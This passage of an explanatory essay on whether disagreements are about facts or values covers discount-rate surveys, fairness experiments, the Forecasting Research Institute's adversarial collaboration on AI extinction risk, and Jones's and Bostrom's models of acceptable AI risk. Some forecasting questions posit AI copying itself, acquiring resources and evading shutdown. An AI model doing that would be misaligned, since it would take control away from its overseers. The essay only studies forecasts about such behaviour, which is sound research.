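Only 36 experts, about 21% of those who gave all the figures, recommended the rate implied by their own δ, η and g (the Ramsey sum, δ + ηg). Some of them may have matched by coincidence. In the 2015 version, 47 experts recommended their own forecast of the interest rate, including 18 who also matched the Ramsey sum.

Everyone else has a *residual*, the recommended rate minus the expert's own Ramsey sum, which averages −1.2 percentage points. Its standard deviation, inferred from the published figures, is about 3.3 points, twice that of the recommended rate, partly because of extreme answers. The discrepancy doesn't show in the medians, which give a Ramsey sum of 0.5 + 1 × 1.6 = 2.1%, almost exactly the median recommendation.

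Part of the residual may come from beliefs that the survey didn't ask about. A more general form of the rule subtracts ½η(η + 1)σ², where σ is the standard deviation of annual growth, because a cautious planner saves more when growth is uncertain. Suppose Rossi answers 0% for δ, 2 for η and 2% for growth. Her answers imply a rate of 4%, but she recommends 2%. Uncertainty about growth could justify the lower rate if she thinks σ is about 8.2%. With a standard estimate of 3.6%, it would lower her rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

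Drupp and colleagues made the same calculation for the real respondents. For the 97 experts who recommended less than their own sum, σ would have to average 11% to close the gap. A σ of 3.6% or less would close it for only seven experts. Some may have been thinking of rare disasters, such as a severe depression, which this formula handles poorly.

The experts gave other reasons in their comments. Twenty wrote about relative prices, for example that nature will become more valuable as it becomes scarcer, and they recommended rates about one percentage point lower than the other experts did. This reason combines a forecast of scarcity with a judgment about what nature is worth. Some who recommended a rate higher than their own sum argued that the government could earn a higher return by investing elsewhere. Others rejected the approach of adding up well-being over time.

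The weight experts put on justice explains only some of the residual. Experts who would consider only market returns recommended a rate two percentage points higher, on average, than those who would consider only justice. But when Drupp and colleagues averaged each expert's interest-rate forecast and Ramsey sum, using the weights that expert had given, the result matched only ten more experts' recommendations, besides the 18 that already matched both figures.

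The residual therefore can't be attributed to the experts' stated beliefs or values. It resembles the loss from an official failing to act on her own beliefs and weights, but an expert who departs from the Ramsey rule may be using a better rule. Some experts may also have answered carelessly, although those whose answers fitted the rule spent about as long on the survey as the others.

Despite their differences, Drupp and colleagues found that 77% of the experts would be comfortable recommending 2%. A government could adopt that rate without knowing why the experts differ, but it would need to know why in order to decide how to combine their answers. Averaging growth forecasts may give a better forecast, while averaging values for δ gives a compromise between moral views. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) argues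 against using any single rate to deal with both kinds of uncertainty.

### Philosophers and the same questions

One respondent wrote that economists have "very little special expertise in knowing the 'right' number". In *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues therefore sent the same survey to 46 philosophers who had published on discounting. Twenty-nine replied, but only 15 gave any figures, and some questions got as few as ten answers.

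| | Philosophers | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended rate, mean | 2.27% | 2.27% |
| Recommended rate, median | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| δ, median | 0% | 0.5% |
| η, median | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Weight on justice, mean | 78.5% | 61.5% |
| Recommendation equals own Ramsey sum | 22% | 21% |
| Recommendation equals own interest-rate forecast | 50% | 27% |

The two groups differed significantly on δ and on the weight given to justice. They did not differ significantly on η, growth, the interest rate or the recommended rate, but with so few philosophers the survey could easily have missed a difference. The 22% who matched their own Ramsey sum can be only two or three people.

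All but one of the philosophers who gave a range would accept 2%. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and Freeman, 2023), the published version, emphasizes the differences behind this agreement more than the working paper's title does. Economists who disliked the Ramsey rule mostly wanted to extend it, for instance to allow for uncertainty, while philosophers more often wanted a different ethical theory. One philosopher would set η to zero for wrongful harms such as climate change and to 1.5 for everything else, an answer that can't be recorded as a single value of η.

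### Hypothetical societies

A researcher can tell everyone to assume the same facts instead of asking for their forecasts, so that any remaining disagreement should come from their values. Mitchell, Tetlock and colleagues used this method in *Judgments of Social Justice* to study the trade-off between equality and efficiency. People who argue about redistribution may disagree about how much it reduces output, or about how much output they would give up for more equality.

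Ordoñez and Mellers (1993), in *Trade-Offs in Fairness and Preference Judgments*, showed participants the average income of each quarter of the population in several imaginary societies. The societies differed in income equality and average income. The researchers told participants to assume that people's contributions were distributed in the same way in every society, so a richer society was simply more efficient. They also varied how closely rewards followed effort.

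Participants then ranked the societies by fairness. The rankings followed equality more closely when rewards had little to do with effort, and average income more closely when rewards depended on effort. So two people with the same idea of fairness could still disagree about redistribution in their own country, because one thinks pay there reflects effort and the other doesn't. Telling participants how far rewards depend on effort removes that source of disagreement.

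In these experiments, the more equal societies also had a richer bottom quarter, so participants who seemed to value equality might have cared only about the poor. Ordoñez and Mellers varied equality and the minimum salary separately and showed 80 Berkeley students pairs of societies. In their fairness rankings, 41% of the students followed the spread of salaries most closely, 34% the minimum salary and 25% the average. Two of the societies had the same minimum salary, but one had an average of $41,000 and a wide spread, and the other an average of $30,000 and a narrower spread. Students who followed the average typically judged the first fairer, while those who followed the spread chose the second. Everyone saw the same figures, so their disagreement looks like a difference in values.

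The first experiment alone would have given a poor idea of what most students considered fair, because it didn't vary how closely salaries tracked work. When the researchers varied this too in a second experiment, with 70 students, 74% of the fairness rankings followed that relationship most closely, 26% followed the minimum salary, and none followed the spread or the average.

Stipulation also fails if participants don't accept the facts they are given. Suppose a researcher tells Moreau and Jansen to assume growth of 2%. They have the same values, so both should recommend 2%. But Moreau expects 1%, and without noticing she assumes 1.5% and recommends that instead. The researcher then records a difference in values that doesn't exist. An AI forecaster told to assume a 1% chance of catastrophe might also shift toward its own estimate.

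Trying several growth rates won't reveal the problem. If the researcher says 4%, Moreau again goes halfway, to 2.5%, and recommends that. Someone who accepts every stipulation but has a δ of 0.5% and an η of 0.5 would also recommend 1.5% and then 2.5%, and would match Moreau at every other growth rate.

The researcher could ask participants afterwards what they had assumed and exclude those who hadn't accepted the stipulation, but this would mostly leave people who already found the stipulated facts plausible. If forecasts and values are correlated, as they were among the discounting experts, excluding the sceptics would also exclude some of the values the researcher wanted to measure.

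## The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The economists' growth forecasts mostly differed by a percentage point or two, whereas people's estimates of the probability that AI will destroy humanity can differ by a factor of more than 100. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, has run two projects to measure and explain that difference.

The first was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar reports that it included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records, mostly on questions about the next year or two. The institute gave participants incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another, but neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

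Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never taken in the arguments for concern, and others thought the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them. The institute therefore brought together two smaller groups in April and May 2023 for an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

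The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of 11 AI safety researchers and generalists whom the study team expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some members of the concerned group. Because the study team chose people who disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't show how much experts disagree in general.

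Over eight weeks the participants read background material, debated on a forum and held a video call with an opponent every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, defined as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

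| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but the sceptics' arguments seem to have had little influence. Three of the six said governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, a shift that followed the release of GPT-4 that spring. Only one mentioned understanding any evidence better, and that evidence was about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

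Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap either. In a closing survey, each group described the other's best arguments much as that group did itself. The sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while the concerned group thought that many things would have to go right for it to survive.

### How much an answer would change one person's mind

The groups may have disagreed about 2100 because they expected different things to happen much sooner. To find out, Rosenberg and colleagues asked about more than 30 events that might happen by 2030. Each participant gave the probability of an event and her probability of a catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then used her overall estimate to calculate her probability of a catastrophe if the event didn't happen, since the overall estimate must be a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities.

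In the report's example, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will try to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate rises to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate must fall to 15.7%. To say how much the answer is worth to her, we need the logarithmic penalty that someone who believes p expects to receive for saying so:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

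With logarithms to base 10, Alice's 20% gives an expected penalty of 0.2173. Once she knows the answer, her expected penalty will be H(0.28) or H(0.157), which average 0.2128 when weighted by 35% and 65%. The *value of information* is the difference, 0.0045. If she could find out for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe, her expected penalty would fall by the full 0.2173, so this answer is worth about 2% of perfect knowledge.

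For most participants, at least one question was worth more than this. The median value of each person's best question was about 5% of the value of perfect knowledge in the concerned group and just under 10% among the sceptics. This comparison, which makes the sceptics look more open to evidence, depends on the scoring rule. Rosenberg and colleagues chose the logarithmic score because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Choosing any proper score also means choosing which action thresholds count. The table repeats the calculation with the Brier score for two questions that the report gives as typical of these medians.

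| | Overall estimate | Chance of the event | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't | Share of perfect knowledge, logarithmic | Share of perfect knowledge, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% | 9.3% | 1.4% |

The sceptic's question is nearly twice as informative as the concerned participant's on the logarithmic score, but less than a third as informative on the Brier score.

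The groups also wanted different evidence. Of the questions with answers due by 2030, each group expected to learn most from one about the views of people like its own members. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named *alignment* researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, would halve their own estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would by 2030 give at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI.

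### How much an answer would bring two people together

The answer to a question may change one person's mind but still leave her as far from her opponent as before. The *value of discrimination* measures how much less two people should expect to disagree once they know the answer.

The question that did best on this measure was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise ways to replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation. METR tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The table shows how the answer would affect the median pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael.

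| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gives a 15% chance of such a finding and Yael 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these into 22% by taking the geometric mean of their odds. They measure disagreement by how much each person would expect to lose on the logarithmic score by using the other's probability. For probabilities p and q, the two losses add up to

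(p − q) × (log-odds of p − log-odds of q).

This disagreement falls by 5.35% on average when the two possible answers are weighted by 22% and 78%. In ordinary percentage points, the gap shrinks from 22.7 to about 21.7.

The expected convergence between Blake and Yael comes from the more likely case, in which the evaluators find nothing and Yael moves toward Blake by becoming less worried. A positive finding would move them further apart, because Yael would react to it much more strongly than Blake would.

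Even this small convergence depends on whose forecast of the finding we use. A forecaster who expects evidence to lower her own estimate on average should already have lowered it. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points if we use Yael's 31.5%, but falls to 20.9 if we use Blake's 15%. We therefore get the 5% only by assuming that Blake is partly right about the next few years.

The figure also covers only a single question. The researchers didn't ask participants what they would think after several surprising answers at once, so the combined effect could be much larger.

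The conditional estimates were not very stable. For one question, participants estimated the probability of catastrophe if AI had killed people in two separate events by 2030, with more deaths in the second. The concerned group's median was 37% after about ten minutes' thought. When the group spent about an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, lower than their overall estimate.

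Participants may also have pictured different events. If told to suppose that an AI resists shutdown, a concerned participant might imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine a harmless incident that only technically counts. The researcher would then wrongly think that they had drawn different conclusions from the same evidence. The researcher would also misread the source of the disagreement in Moreau's case, because she only half accepted the growth rate she was given.

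### More outcomes and more time

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years. Besides extinction, the set included AI halving the world's population and AI reducing average well-being below 4 out of 10. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one of these would happen, and the median sceptic gave 30%.

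| When the first of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

(The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

This question differs from the original in both the outcomes that count and the time allowed. We can make these changes one at a time.

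| | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in percentage points | Concerned odds ÷ sceptical odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 208 |
| Wider set of outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 6.5 |
| Wider set of outcomes by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.6 |

Measured in percentage points, the gap widens when we count more outcomes and narrows only when we then extend the horizon. Measured in odds, most of the narrowing comes from counting more outcomes. The contribution of each step might change again if we extended the horizon first, just as the contributions of Lind's errors changed when we corrected them in a different order.

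Although their totals are similar, the groups expect different futures. The concerned group's medians for three kinds of extinction by 2100 (deliberate human misuse of AI, AI acting intentionally, and AI acting by accident) add up to 15.5%, while the sceptics' add up to 0.06%. The sceptics worried more than the concerned group about lesser harms this century. For example, they gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a severe drop in well-being, compared with the concerned group's 2%. The groups also disagree about more than whether a few people would survive a disaster. The median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100 was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics.

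A single total also depends on an implicit choice of outcome weights, because adding the probabilities together treats low well-being as equivalent to extinction, and a disaster in 2700 as equivalent to one in 2070. If extinction instead counts as ten times as bad as the other outcomes, then, using the medians as a rough guide, the concerned group expects about 21 times as much harm by 2100 as the sceptics do, compared with 4.6 times with equal weights. Anyone who gives less weight to later harms will also see less agreement over the 1,000 years, because the sceptics expect most of the harm to come later.

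Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 88% in the concerned group and 90% in the sceptical group. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people and that robots would lag behind software, and they thought society might decide not to use powerful AI widely.

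### Paying for forecasts of extinction

Nobody can yet check these estimates for 2100, and promising to pay for accurate ones wouldn't help. Extinction is the extreme case of state-dependent utility, because money is worth nothing if it happens. Like the Democrat and the Republican who would enjoy a prize more if their own side won, a forecaster does best by shifting her stated odds towards the outcome in which the reward is worth more to her. Here that outcome is survival, so her best answer for the chance of extinction is 0%, whether she believes it is 0.12% or 20%. A bet fails for the same reason, because nobody could collect the winnings for predicting extinction.

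Paying in advance solves part of the problem. A sceptic could give a concerned person $100 today, and she could repay it with interest in ten years if humanity still exists. Someone who sees a 20% chance of extinction in that time should be willing to repay 25% more than someone who is certain of survival, or about 2.3 percentage points more interest a year. But the interest rate people accept also depends on how patient they are and how badly they need the money, and these could easily have a larger effect. If people put the chance of extinction below 1%, the effect of their beliefs on the rate would be too small to notice.

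The tournament used a substitute called *reciprocal scoring*. *Improving judgments of existential risk* describes this method, in which top forecasters try to predict each other's judgments. Researchers can reward the predictions as soon as they have everyone's forecasts, while people can still spend the money, so the value of the reward no longer depends on whether humanity survives. Tsakas's proxies similarly replace the event with something in which the person has no separate stake.

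The reward is tied less closely to the truth than an ordinary score is. If a forecaster thinks the others are well informed and trying to be accurate, her own estimate of the risk is also a good guess at theirs. But if she thinks they are wrong, she does best by predicting their mistaken estimate. Someone who believes the risk is 20% but expects the superforecasters' median to be 0.4% should predict 0.4%, so the reward gives her no reason to reveal her own estimate.

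Reciprocal scoring also can't remove the effect of a value that the whole group shares. Suppose all the forecasters in a group double their odds as a precaution, and they all know that the others do this. Each then scores best by predicting the doubled odds, so the researcher will find that they predict each other's forecasts very accurately, even though those forecasts exaggerate the risk.

In the later collaboration, the institute paid participants by the hour, which neither encouraged nor discouraged exaggeration.

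### What the estimates can say about values

Both groups answered the same question with a probability, so the gap between them appears to be a difference in belief. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask participants how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the cost of preventing one. Without those judgments, nobody can calculate how much of the groups' disagreement about what to do would come from their preferences.

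Values might still have affected the stated probabilities, and deliberate shading could in principle explain the whole gap. If everyone believed the probability was 0.12%, but the concerned participants considered a missed catastrophe 208 times as bad as a false alarm and multiplied their odds by 208, they would state 20%. A check for contradictory answers might not reveal this, because people who inflated all their estimates of catastrophe by the same factor could still give consistent conditional probabilities.

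Other answers make such shading an unlikely explanation. People who want to be cautious about catastrophe have no obvious reason to forecast rapid economic growth. Yet the median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that global output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the median sceptic gave 2%. Even the highest estimate among the sceptics, 11.2%, was below the lowest in the concerned group, 15%. The groups therefore seem to hold different beliefs about what AI will do.

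Motivated reasoning is harder to rule out, because it can shape a person's whole picture of the future. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far "potentially non-epistemic factors" affect these beliefs. They also describe differences in worldview. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from what happened to many large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. Trusting one kind of argument is a belief about what predicts the future well, but a person may have acquired that belief through training, temperament or social circle. The researchers can't separate these influences with 22 people selected for their opinions.

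A few comments suggest that some sceptics gave catastrophe a very high outcome weight. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance. These were incidental remarks by individuals, so they can't replace a question put to everyone.

### What events by 2030 can settle

Most of the short-term questions will have answers by the end of 2030. Those answers may show which group is better at forecasting AI without showing which is right about extinction. For example, the median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment, and the median sceptic gave 10%. If the government introduces the requirement, the concerned group will have made the much better forecast, but neither median participant would change their estimate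 of catastrophe because of it.

Progress in AI's abilities doesn't clearly favour one group either. In the tournament, the superforecasters predicted that AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, so both predictions were too late, the superforecasters' by more. In the later project, however, the sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, while the concerned group gave it 10%. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 20% if AI succeeded, slightly lower than the estimate of about 24% if it failed.

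The groups disagree more on the question about replication, resources and deactivation. The median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of a positive finding and the median sceptic 1%, so such a finding would be strong evidence that the concerned group understood the next few years better. A positive finding could come at any time, but a negative answer, which accounts for most of the expected convergence, can't be final before the end of 2030.

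The wording could also delay a positive answer. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the report objected that one detailed criterion, apparently for this question, was much harder than the others and would take a team of human engineers to meet. A model could alarm its testers and still fall short of that criterion.

Concerned participants also disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some would worry more because dangerous AI would have arrived sooner than they expected, while others would worry less because the evaluators would have detected the abilities in time for governments to respond. With a positive finding, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.10% to 1%, which is still a twentieth of the concerned group's final median.

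## From a probability of AI catastrophe to a policy choice

The adversarial collaboration on AI risk ended with median forecasts of 20% and 0.12%, but nobody asked the forecasters to choose a policy. Suppose they had to decide whether to support a slowdown in AI development that was certain to prevent a catastrophe. Let *a* be the loss from a needless slowdown and *b* the loss from a catastrophe that the slowdown would have prevented. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% should support the slowdown if b/a is above 4, while someone who puts it at 0.12% should support it if b/a is above about 832.

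Two people with these forecasts and the same outcome weights disagree about the slowdown only when b/a is between 4 and 832. Both support it above that range, and neither does below it. For two people with the same forecast to be as far apart, one would have to weight a catastrophe 208 times as heavily as the other.

Novak puts the probability at 20% and Amari at 0.12%. In every row of this table, Novak supports the slowdown and Amari opposes it. The last two columns show what Amari would do if she replaced one of her two inputs with Novak's.

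| Novak's b/a | Amari's b/a | Amari with Novak's probability | Amari with Novak's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | Supports | Opposes |
| 1,000 | 2 | Opposes | Supports |
| 1,000 | 50 | Supports | Supports |
| 100 | 2 | Opposes | Opposes |

Only a new forecast would change Amari's mind in the first row, and only new weights in the second. In the third row either would be enough, and in the fourth she would need both. The two probabilities are the same in every row, so we can't tell from them why Novak and Amari disagree about the slowdown.

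The ratio depends heavily on what the slowdown costs. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American. At that value, removing an immediate 0.12% risk of death is worth $12,000 per person, or about 30% of a year's consumption. Even Amari should therefore support a slowdown that cost each American less than that. (The figure is too high for a risk spread over the rest of the century, since many of today's 40-year-olds will have died of something else by then.)

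The sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' study who wanted the same policy response to a 1% and a 25% chance of disaster explained that "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". That reasoning holds for a fully effective measure if b/a is above 99. If the measure is burdensome enough to bring the ratio down to 50, someone who believes 25% should support it and someone who believes 1% should not. We also can't tell from the remark what this sceptic would do at 0.12%.

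### Whether the slowdown would work

No real slowdown is certain to succeed. Let p₀ be the probability of catastrophe without it and p₁ the probability with it. If it costs the same whether or not a catastrophe follows, it is worth supporting when

p₀ − p₁ > a/(a + b).

The right-hand side is the usual action threshold, with the reduction in probability in place of the probability itself. If the slowdown halves the risk, Novak needs a b/a above 9 instead of 4 to justify it, and Amari needs one above about 1,666.

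The *effectiveness* of a measure is the share of the risk that it removes. Estimates of effectiveness are beliefs, so people who agree about both the risk and the weights can still disagree about policy. Suppose three people all put the risk at 20% and have a threshold of 1%. One thinks a slowdown would cut the risk to 10%, and supports it. Another expects a cut to 19.5%, and opposes it. The third opposes it because she thinks it would raise the risk to 22%, and her opposition will be stronger the worse she considers a catastrophe. An observer who knew only that she put the risk at 20% and opposed the slowdown might conclude that she didn't much mind a catastrophe.

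Her view isn't far-fetched. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less scrupulous developers or secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI would advance explosively once the pause ended.

The 20% and 0.12% also don't quite match p₀, the risk without regulation, because they are forecasts of what will happen and so already include whatever each person expects governments to do. Someone may give a low probability because she expects strict regulation and thinks it works. An analyst who used her figure as p₀ would wrongly conclude that she had little reason to support regulation.

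### How much risk to accept for growth

Jones's model shows how far outcome weights can move the acceptable risk. He supposes that advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. (He calls the risk figures "completely made up".) Society chooses how many years to run it. Because the 10% gain is ten times the 1% risk, another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Today a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption (roughly $250,000 compared with $40,000).

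The multiple rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they lose more by dying. How fast it rises depends on γ, which, like η in the Ramsey rule, measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption grows. In the table, c is consumption relative to today's.

| γ | Value of a year of life ÷ consumption | Consumption when society should stop | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
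|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

Among the economists who answered the discounting survey, the median η was 1 and the answers ranged from 0 to 5. Ordinary disagreement about η is therefore enough to move the acceptable risk of human extinction from one in three to 2% or less. But beliefs matter just as much. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the benefit of another year is only five times its risk. That is already below six, so society should not start under any of the three values of γ.

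Jones also considers a single choice between using AI and never using it, with all the risk coming at once. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, the benefit of consumption has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption adds little to the value of a life. The benefit of living longer has no such limit, and longer lives directly offset the risk of death.

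Amari's 0.12% is below every figure in the table, so on these assumptions she would always use the AI. Novak's 20% is below the limits in the top row and the last column, and above all the others. The last column differs from the first only in a forecast about medicine. If Novak and a colleague both had a γ of 2 and both put the risk at 20%, they would still disagree about using the AI if only one of them expected it to halve the death rate, so the risk a person finds acceptable depends on their forecasts as well as their values.

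Jones points out that his model leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds to the model, and a correction in August 2025 showed that pausing is best in some cases that the original calculation had missed. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would consider extinction worse, so their limits would be lower than his.

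### Whose lives count

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching it kills everyone, launching now beats never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

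so any risk below 97% is acceptable. If the gain were only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

A delay can reduce the risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best delay depends on how quickly safety research lowers the risk. His formula gives these delays for someone who, like Novak, starts with a 20% risk.

| Fall in the risk each year | Best delay |
|---|---|
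| 1% | None |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 20% | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

How much a delay helps depends on the rate of progress. Waiting is pointless if progress is slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is fast. Two people who both start from a 20% probability of catastrophe and care only about people alive today could therefore differ by three years in how long they would wait, solely because they disagree about this rate. With Amari's starting probability of 0.12%, waiting isn't worthwhile at any of these rates.

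Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but we can extend his inequality to include them. Suppose that humanity would otherwise continue at its present size for F years, with lives of equal value whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. Adding F to both sides of the comparison gives

x < 1,360/(1,400 + F).

| How long humanity would otherwise last | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
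| Future people not counted | 97% |
| 10,000 years | 12% |
| 1 million years | 0.14% |
| 10 million years | 0.014% |

With a million years at stake, the limit is just above Amari's estimate, and with ten million even she should refuse. Changing whose lives count can therefore reverse the decision for either of them, while no value of γ in Jones's table reverses Amari's.

However, this calculation assumes that humanity is safe without superintelligence. Suppose instead that humanity has a 90% chance of reaching that long future without superintelligence, and is certain to reach it after a successful launch. The limit is then about 21% for a future of 10,000 years, and it never falls below 10%, however long the future is. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also weighs the risk of launching against other dangers, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent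 could be "a rational gamble for humanity". Jones finds that concern for future people can even favour taking more risk. If AI doubled the length of every future life, someone who added up well-being would accept a risk of up to 50%.

Besides objecting to the missing generations, the mathematician Olle Häggström doubts in *Full speed ahead!* that most people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. On that view, a model that puts the limit at 97% doesn't represent their preferences. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom partly allows for the doubt about preferences. He notes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, and when he gives less value to each additional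 year, the best delays get somewhat longer. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that its narrow focus was the correct one.

The demand for consent fits neither *b* nor *a*. Someone could agree with Bostrom about every probability and outcome weight and still oppose a launch that most people had not consented to.

### Whether new probabilities change priorities

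If people's policy views depend on their forecasts, changing the forecasts should change the views. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a Harvard event where Soares argued that superhuman AI would threaten humanity with extinction. They matched 89 people's answers from before and after the event. The event also included counterarguments and questions.

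| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

Both measures rose, but this doesn't show that the new probabilities caused the stronger agreement. The talk may have affected people's priorities directly, for instance by making extinction more vivid. Kestin and Soares don't report whether the people who raised their probabilities were the ones who came to agree more strongly. They had no comparison group, and people who had just heard a speaker argue for concern may have felt some pressure to share it.

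The answers from before the talk are more informative. About 43% of the audience put the probability below 40%, yet only 7% didn't agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority. So at least 36% gave a probability below 40% and still agreed, which shows that people could care about the risk without thinking its probability was high. But the question didn't include a trade-off, and someone who agreed might still refuse to give up any economic growth to reduce the risk.

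Kestin and Soares did ask for the probability if AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded", which is closer to p₀ than an ordinary forecast is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about the severity of 24 risks and who is responsible for dealing with them. Their answers don't show what they would give up to reduce those risks.

### Whether one probability is enough

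*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability is the wrong summary of AI risk. Lohn imagines a die with three hidden sides and three visible ones, one of which has a star. The evidence guarantees a star on only one of the six sides, but up to four could have one. Someone who judges by the visible sides would put the probability of rolling a star at one in three.

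Lohn would therefore record three numbers that add up to one: the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it, and the remaining ignorance. He calls the first number "Belief", but it is not a stated probability. To get a probability, he divides the first number by the sum of the first two.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
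| Concerned, version 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% |
| Concerned, version 2 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |
| Sceptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |

In version 2, the concerned person sees no more evidence for a catastrophe than the sceptic does, but the two differ over the evidence against it and over how much they don't know. Lohn therefore proposes asking experts two extra questions, about the strength of the evidence on each side.

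These answers would help decide whether to pay for more research, which is more useful when people know little. They don't replace a probability in the policy choice itself. In version 2, the evidence is compatible with any probability from 0.05% to 99.85%. If the action threshold is 1%, a person who plans for the worst will support a slowdown, while one who acts only on positive evidence will not. An analyst therefore also has to measure people's preferences about how to act under ignorance.

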